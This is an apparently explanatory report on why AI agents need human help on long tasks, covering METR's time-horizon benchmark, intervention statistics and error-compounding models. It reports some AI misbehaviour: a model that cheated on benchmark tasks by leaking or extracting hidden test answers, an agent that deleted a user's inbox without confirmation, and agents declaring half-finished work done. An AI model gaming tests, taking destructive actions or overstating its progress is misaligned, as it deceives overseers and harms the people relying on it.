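# What limits how long AI agents can work on their own

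## What it means for an AI agent to work on its own for a long time

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. The best-known agents write software. Two of them, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can read and change files and run programs on a user's computer. People also use agents to sort email, analyse data and run machine-learning experiments.

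According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers and engineers disagree about why agents still need this help, partly because they use "long" to refer to several different measurements.

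### One run, step by step

A programmer might give an agent a small job, such as fixing a failing automatic test in the code for a shop's website. The test checks a function that calculates discounted prices. For 10% off a price of 200, the function should return 180, but it returns 190 because it subtracts 10 instead of 10%.

The request passes through the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, checks and restarts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex's harness puts ahead of a request before the loop starts: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call, rules about which files it may change, and the folder it is working in. The model receives all of this as tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word.

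1. The model reads the instructions and the request, and outputs a command to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the result to the record: one failure, expected 180, got 190.
2. The model reads the whole record again, now with the test result at the end, and outputs a command to open the file with the pricing code. The harness adds the file's text.
3. The model outputs a corrected line of code. The harness writes it into the file.
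4. The model outputs the test command once more. The harness runs the tests, and they pass.
5. The model outputs an ordinary message telling the programmer that the discount now works. The message contains no command, so the harness displays it and stops.

A step is one model response and the action it triggers, so this run took four steps and a closing message. Real fixes are often a little longer. In the example in ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the agent reads several files, then runs the tests a third time after fixing a problem that a style checker found.

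In Codex the model keeps nothing between steps, so the harness sends it the record each time, and the text it must read grows with every action. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle at one step, including its own output. Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of actions and fill the window, at which point Codex replaces the record with a shorter version (engineers call this compaction).

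The run above ended because the model stopped issuing commands, not because the test passed. If the model had announced success right after step 3, the harness would still have stopped, and nobody would have run the test. A run can also end when the model asks the user a question, when the user interrupts, or when the run reaches a limit on time or tokens.

### Three meanings of "long"

Run time is how long an agent works, measured by the clock. Task length is how many hours a skilled person would need to do the same job. Time between interventions is how long the agent works without one. An intervention is any point during a task when a person corrects, redirects, approves or stops the agent.

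Task length, run time and the longest stretch without a person can differ widely for the same job. In an invented example, a company wants to move its invoicing program from one payment service to another, which would take a skilled programmer ten hours. An agent does it in one hour of run time. Ten minutes in, it stops to ask which of two rounding rules the company uses, and the programmer answers. At minute forty, the programmer notices that the agent is rewriting a module the company plans to delete, and tells it to leave that module alone. The agent finishes twenty minutes later. The task length was ten hours, the run time was one hour, and the longest stretch without a person was thirty minutes. It would be accurate to say either that the agent did ten hours of work or that it never worked alone for more than half an hour. If the programmer was at lunch when the agent asked about rounding,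 the elapsed time could have been three hours.

Task length gets most of the public attention, through a measure called the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, lets agents try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' success rates (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). The horizon measures how much human labour, done in sequence, an agent can replace. Readers often take a ten-hour horizon to mean that an agent can work alone for ten hours, but METR (2026), in a note by one of the paper's main authors, says that a time horizon "is not the length of time AIs can work independently". Agents are usually several times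 faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking up less (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, questions and answers).

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares METR's estimate of what an agent can do with how long agents run in actual use. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours about half the time. In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and only about one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. METR's figure is about 400 times the median, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. METR measures how long self-contained test tasks take humans, and the agent has nobody to ask while doing them.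 Anthropic measured how long the agent ran on whatever people requested, and many of those requests were probably small. Even the longest stretches may have involved the user, since Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action.

Anthropic concluded that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. That may be right. The longest stretches of agents working on their own grew smoothly over several months instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' habits matter as well as the models' ability. But the comparison with METR's tasks can't establish Anthropic's conclusion, because those tasks are tidier than real work.

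The time between interventions depends on the person as well as the agent. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently switched from approving each action to watching for problems. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason (35% of cases) was to offer the user a choice between approaches, so a stop does not always mean the agent failed.

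A count of interventions also doesn't measure how much work each one takes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Human work did not necessarily fall by the same two fifths. METR warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

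Separating the three quantities makes it easier to see what a headline figure leaves out. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure is the total run time of many agents working in parallel, so it doesn't show how long any one of them ran unattended. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 25.6% of a sample of Codex users had delegated at least one job that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. This figure measures task length, but not how many of those jobs succeeded or how much help the agents needed.

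### Why running longer is the easy part

A few lines of code can keep an agent running indefinitely. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describes a popular script called the "Ralph loop", which picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls the agent, runs the tests, and records what happened in a file. It then repeats these steps, restarting the agent whenever it stops. Li (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that all agent systems can keep going.

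Suppose instead that the discount test had failed because the computer running it had no connection to the price database. No change to the code could fix that. An agent in a Ralph loop might still change a line, run the test, get the same failure and change another line. The loop itself would be working, but after ten hours the project would be further behind than when the agent started, because the programmer would have to undo the pointless edits.

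A long run without problems is also weak evidence that the next one will go well. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried out an agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she used it on her real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction and deleted everything without asking for confirmation, while she ran to the computer to stop it.

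Progress is hard because later steps depend on earlier ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a mistake on one problem doesn't affect the next and a thousand agents could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only if the agent remembers what it has already tried. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes the typical failures on such tasks: the agent loses track of an earlier decision or drifts from its goal but keeps running, or it stops and declares a half-finished job done.

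So a record run time should be reported with the number of hours a person would need for the same work. Osmani cites Anthropic's internal tests of a Claude Sonnet model, in which the agent coded for more than 30 hours and, in one run, produced an 11,000-line workplace chat application. Neither figure shows how long a person would have taken to write an equally good application, or how much repair this one needed afterwards.

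### Three proposed limits

People who work on the problem give three main answers about what would have to change for agents to make progress unattended for much longer: the amount of computing power, the engineering around the model, or the human judgement that gives the work its direction.

One argument is that compute limits how long agents can work on their own, because every step uses chip time. Extra chip time can also make up for a lack of skill. An agent that fails half the time can make four attempts while other agents check the results, and a research agent with ten candidate ideas can test all ten. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. By November the top figure was $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.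 AI research experiments also need chips, so an agent with a good idea has to wait if none are available. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The strongest point in the argument's favour is that people will want to run more agents as the agents become more capable, so compute would be the limit that remained after the others had gone. Even AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which treats other weaknesses as the present obstacle, lists compute among the bottlenecks that could remain once agents overcome them.

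Many engineers think the limit lies in the harness, the software around the model. They say models can already do almost any single step of a long job, but fail to carry the work over from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues find that the harness, rather than the model, often determines how long a task an agent can complete, since the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Osmani recommends keeping the plan and notes in files outside the context window, saving the state of the work so that a crash doesn't end the run, defining what counts as finished before the agent starts, and having a separate evaluator judge the result, because models grade their own work too generously. His main example is a solver for the Boltzmann equations in physics, which Claude Opus 4.6 built over a few days using a plan file, a log and a loop that repeatedly prompted it to check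 whether the job was done. The solver's results agreed with those of an established program to within one percent, and Osmani estimates that the work would have taken a researcher months or years. Engineers who hold this view argue that if ordinary software practice can extend a run that far, there is no reason to wait for a better model or a bigger budget.

One argument for human judgement is that neither money nor software helps an agent that is working on the wrong thing. A test can show that the discount function returns 180, but not whether the shop should offer discounts. The longer the job, the more such choices it contains and the more work depends on each, so a faster agent mostly reaches the next choice sooner. In practice, people still make most of these choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions,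 found that people made some 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry the work out. The agent also did more unaided when it had expert direction, taking about twelve actions per instruction from an expert in the subject and about five per instruction from a novice. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of the text that its agents produce.

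## How long a task agents can finish on benchmarks

How much each of these limits matters depends partly on how far agents get when most of them are removed. METR's time-horizon benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, comes close to testing this. The instructions are complete, the goal is fixed, a program scores the result, and METR checks afterwards that the agent had enough tokens. Between 2023 and 2026, the best agents went from finishing tasks of a few minutes to finishing tasks of many hours, though the figures became harder to trust as they grew.

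### From timed people to a curve

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years of experience on average. It asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the result is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

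The agent then attempts each task in six separate runs, with a limit on tokens and time, and a scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct any wrong marks.

The last stage turns these marks into one number per agent. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives a probability of success for every task length. If t is the human time in minutes and p is the agent's chance of success, the formula is

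ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β sets how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. Because time enters as a logarithm, each doubling of length lowers the left side by β, whether the task grows from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten. Both numbers are fitted to the recorded successes and failures, with less weight on large families of similar tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right side equals zero, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it equals ln 4, or about 1.39.

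METR first estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, according to METR's report as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points determine the curve. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings and lowers the log-odds of success from 1.39 to 0, so β is 1.39 divided by 2.45, or about 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. An 8-hour task is 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% point, so its log-odds are −1.02 and the predicted success rate is about 26%.

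So GPT-5 failed one in five 25-minute tasks but had a fair chance of finishing one that takes a full day. This pattern is relevant to how errors build up during a run. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could completely change the result.

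At its 50% horizon, an agent may reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This weakens the idea that extra computing power can make up for a lack of skill. Four independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 94% of the time, but if the agent always fails on a third of the tasks, no number of attempts will get it much past two thirds.

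### The measurements so far

METR's original paper, from March 2025, covered models from 2019 on and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. People still quote that figure, but it is now mostly of historical interest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It also removed or repaired some tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

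The new tasks changed the scores of existing models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, which, with the slope calculated above, would raise its predicted success on an 8-hour task from 26% to 34%. The horizons of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With the early models lower and the recent ones higher, the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old scores for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

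In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median guess was 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the estimate is uncertain (see the 95% confidence intervals in the table).

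| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
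| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, at 16 hours or more. METR noted in the same update that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

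METR introduced a new set of tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that depend on judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no confidence interval for either number, and adds that most of the times given for people to finish the new tasks are estimates.

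A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the 131 days METR calculated in January for models since 2023 and the 89 days it calculated for models since 2024. The November figure suggests that the fast pace of recent years has continued, but it doesn't show further acceleration. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow tenfold every year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month figure.

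### Why the measurements are becoming unreliable

To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. If an agent solves nearly all tasks up to eight hours long and two thirds of the longer ones, its 50% point lies beyond most of METR's tasks, and METR can find it only by extending the curve into a range with little data. A few different results on the longest tasks could then change the estimate by many hours. The top of the confidence interval was about four times the bottom for GPT-5 and more than twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6.

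Adding more long tasks helps. With the larger set, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times METR's best estimate. But long tasks take a lot of expert time to calibrate. Having four people attempt a 40-hour task would take up to 160 hours, and some of them might fail. Asking an expert to guess the task's length takes much less time but introduces a different error. If the expert guesses 20 hours for a task that really takes 40, an agent that finishes it gets credit for only half the work.

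Adding more tasks to a benchmark can't fix the problem of reward hacking. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same simple harness. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

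METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

- When it counted every cheating attempt as a failure, which is its usual rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- When it counted the attempts as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours.
- When it discarded the attempts, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a number, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success is clearly too generous, because finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show whether the model could have worked it out. Discarding those runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording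 of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different range.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it isn't new evidence that the trend has continued.

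### Whether the trend will continue

The trend matters most to people who use it to predict when agents will manage much longer projects. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from a horizon of one working week to one working year takes 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and more than three years at seven months per doubling. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

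The best reason to extrapolate the trend is that it has held for a long time. METR's March 2025 paper also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but steady doubling fitted much better than either. Some critics would prefer an S-shaped curve, which levels off. METR replies that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and that small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where that would happen. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like steady doubling.

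The doubling time is also less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for these errors. Depending on the assumptions, the horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because METR's averages leave out the people who would have needed longest. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every human time is too short by the same proportion, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. At the current pace, even a factor of 2.3 would shift the date of a one-year horizon by only about four months.

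ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time. More skilled people work faster, so long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional. The error would grow with task length, making recent models look weaker relative to old ones than they really are. METR also relies on estimates for long tasks, which could bias the doubling time in either direction if experts systematically misjudge big jobs. METR has timed people on too few long tasks to rule out either bias.

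A time-horizon series based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, covers tasks that METR didn't choose. In early 2026 its horizons were doubling about every five months, close to METR's rate, which supports the trend. But they were almost four times as long as METR's, or nearly two doublings, so models reached any given horizon about ten months earlier on WeirdML. A figure such as "a 12-hour horizon" therefore means little unless one also says which tasks it refers to.

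Nguyen and Fithian object on more technical grounds that equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal steps in ability. They dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" lack a proper scale.

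This objection only slightly weakens the case for the trend up to now. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own estimates of each model's ability, rescaled, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The objection is a bigger problem for forecasts. Their data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. If there is another flat stretch between one week and one month, horizons could rise quickly through that range with little real improvement in the models. If there is a steep stretch, horizons would seem to stall even if the models kept improving steadily.

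Critics also object that METR's original tasks are tidier than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. METR largely agrees. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. It also says that its horizons are closer to what a new hire could do in the given time than to what someone familiar with the project could. METR responds that other fields show similar exponential growth from different starting points. That argument works only where the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time predicted little.

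The recent pace may also come partly from a one-time boost from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. AI companies used to use a small share of their computing power for it, then increased that share sharply. Once the share is large, they can't keep increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning faster than their total computing power. On this argument, growth in task length should return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027.

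The evidence for such a boost is mixed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and saw no very large jumps. This looks more like a gradual speed-up than a sudden one. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 also shows no return to the old seven-month pace, although a slowdown that began in the second half of that year would hardly be visible yet.

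Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and most of the tasks in METR's series are of this kind. Horizons may therefore grow faster on these tasks than on others. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has already happened, because horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work at 80% success. The 33-fold gap comes from comparing OpenAI's data with a conversion from a different index of AI capability, so it casts doubt on the extrapolation more than on METR's direct measurements.

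## How small errors add up over a long run

METR's curves show how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a long task has many steps and each can go wrong, so the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of getting each step right.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an agent has the same chance e of making an error at every step, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − e, through two steps with probability (1 − e)², and through n steps with probability

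(1 − e)^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it finishes 100 steps 37% of the time. It finishes 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts.

Real agents recover from some of their errors. An agent that mistypes the formula for a discount may see the test fail and correct the line. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, only the rest are fatal, and the chance of finishing n steps becomes

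(1 − e × (1 − r))^n

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors makes a fatal error on 0.1% of steps. It finishes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time, as often as an agent with the same error rate that can't repair its errors finishes a 100-step task.

The hazard rate, e × (1 − r), is the chance of a fatal error at the next step given that none has happened yet. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the hazard rate gives approximately the number of steps in a run that an agent has a 50% chance of finishing.

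| Errors per step | Share repaired | Steps finished half the time | Success over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | none | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | none | 138 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 138 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 693 | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Halving the number of errors an agent makes doubles how long it can work on its own, and so does halving the share of errors it leaves unrepaired. Raising the share it repairs from 90% to 95% therefore has the same effect as raising it from zero to 50%.

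The more accurate an agent already is, the more steps it gains from a small improvement in accuracy per step. Raising step accuracy from 60% to 70% increases the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without error from 1.4 to 1.9. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% increases that number from 69 to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that benchmarks made of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A model that goes from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% seems to be stalling, but the number of steps it can complete doubles each time.

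### A half-life for agents

Steps vary in size, so it is hard to compare one agent's 100 steps with another's. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data but measured length in human working time. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays exponentially, like a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If h is the half-life, the chance of success on a task of length t is

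2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If Tuesday's work is as hard as Monday's, an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's right has a 25% chance of getting both right. An agent can therefore have an eight-hour horizon but not a 16-hour one, even when the second day's work is no harder.

Ord's model uses one number per agent and METR's curve uses two, so only Ord's model predicts a fixed ratio between an agent's horizons at different success rates. Success is 80% when t/h equals ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, so every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do only ten-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

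Ord checked the prediction against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. He considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well. Its first measured horizons were 25 and 137 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. With a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 137 minutes, it should succeed on 88% of 25-minute tasks and 9% of eight-hour tasks, but METR's fitted curve gives 80% and 26%. GPT-5 therefore fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard rate predicts.

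The ratio for any single model is uncertain. According to *tdko's Shortform*, the 95% intervals for GPT-5 ran from 1 to 4.5 hours at 50% success and from 8 to 65 minutes at 80%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the same generation of METR's data, and the resulting curve for GPT-5 implies a ratio of 0.29. The pattern across models is more certain. On the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, nine of the ten leading models in Zhao's analysis had a best-estimate ratio of a quarter or less.

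In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a second number, k, that lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the half-life model when k is 1, but when k is below 1 the hazard rate falls with time. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For the people who did METR's tasks, k was about 0.37. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. He also warned that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, so nobody knows how long a task can be for agents to complete it 99% of the time.

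The ratio could also be low because some tasks may be harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that, for some agent, half of a benchmark's tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of ten hours, with a constant hazard rate within each task. Across the whole benchmark, success is 80% at about 20 minutes and 50% at about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hard tasks pull down the success rate at short lengths, while at lengths of several hours nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks. This change in which tasks succeed is the only reason the agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on.

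Zhao proved that a mixture of this kind can reproduce any curve of METR's type whose ratio is a quarter or less. With the right mixture, such a curve could arise even if the hazard rate rose within every task. The curve alone therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they go on, so Ord's second conclusion is as uncertain as his first.

Repeated runs of the same task give better evidence. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a group of tasks. If every run were a coin toss, two runs at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent could always do half the tasks and never do the others, that figure would be 50%. In METR's data, repeated runs agree much more often than coin tosses would, and GPT-5 failed some tasks every time. The low ratios are therefore most likely because tasks differ in kind, and an agent fails some of them on every attempt. The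 arithmetic of a chain describes such tasks poorly, because if an agent can't do one of the steps, making it more reliable at the others won't help.

Zhao used the agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard rate changes within a task after accounting for these differences. None of his main analyses found a falling rate. On METR's older tasks, the rate appeared to rise for all five leading models. It also appeared to rise on the newer tasks for three of the five models he could test by pairing runs from different batches. But when he used only the newer tasks that people had timed, the rate didn't clearly rise for any of ten leading models.

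His estimate also assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplied the previous result by one given number and added another. He made 100 chains and ran each eight times at each length. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but it got the same steps right in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop in both models.

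If METR's longer tasks are harder from the start, the results could look the same as if the agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing at any given moment, rose during the run. METR's data show only whether the agent finished, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How the error rate changes during a run

Experiments that score every step can show directly whether the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues built one that requires no planning or outside knowledge from the model. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

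The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% accuracy would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Accuracy fell as the run went on, even though a turn counted as correct whenever the model added the right number to its own previous total, whether or not that total was right.

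Either the growing length of the record or the errors in it could explain the fall in accuracy. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a correct record, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length caused part of the fall. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record but still got worse when it contained errors.

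Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, which after a string of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Because earlier errors make later ones more likely, the steps are not independent, as the formula assumes they are, and long runs are less likely to succeed than it predicts.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons: the models' reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers instead of likely text, and the models worked out each answer without seeing their reasoning from earlier turns. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped much less. Gemma 3 improved at first but used up its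 context window sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could chain within a single response while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a hazard rate of about one fatal error per 10,000 additions. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

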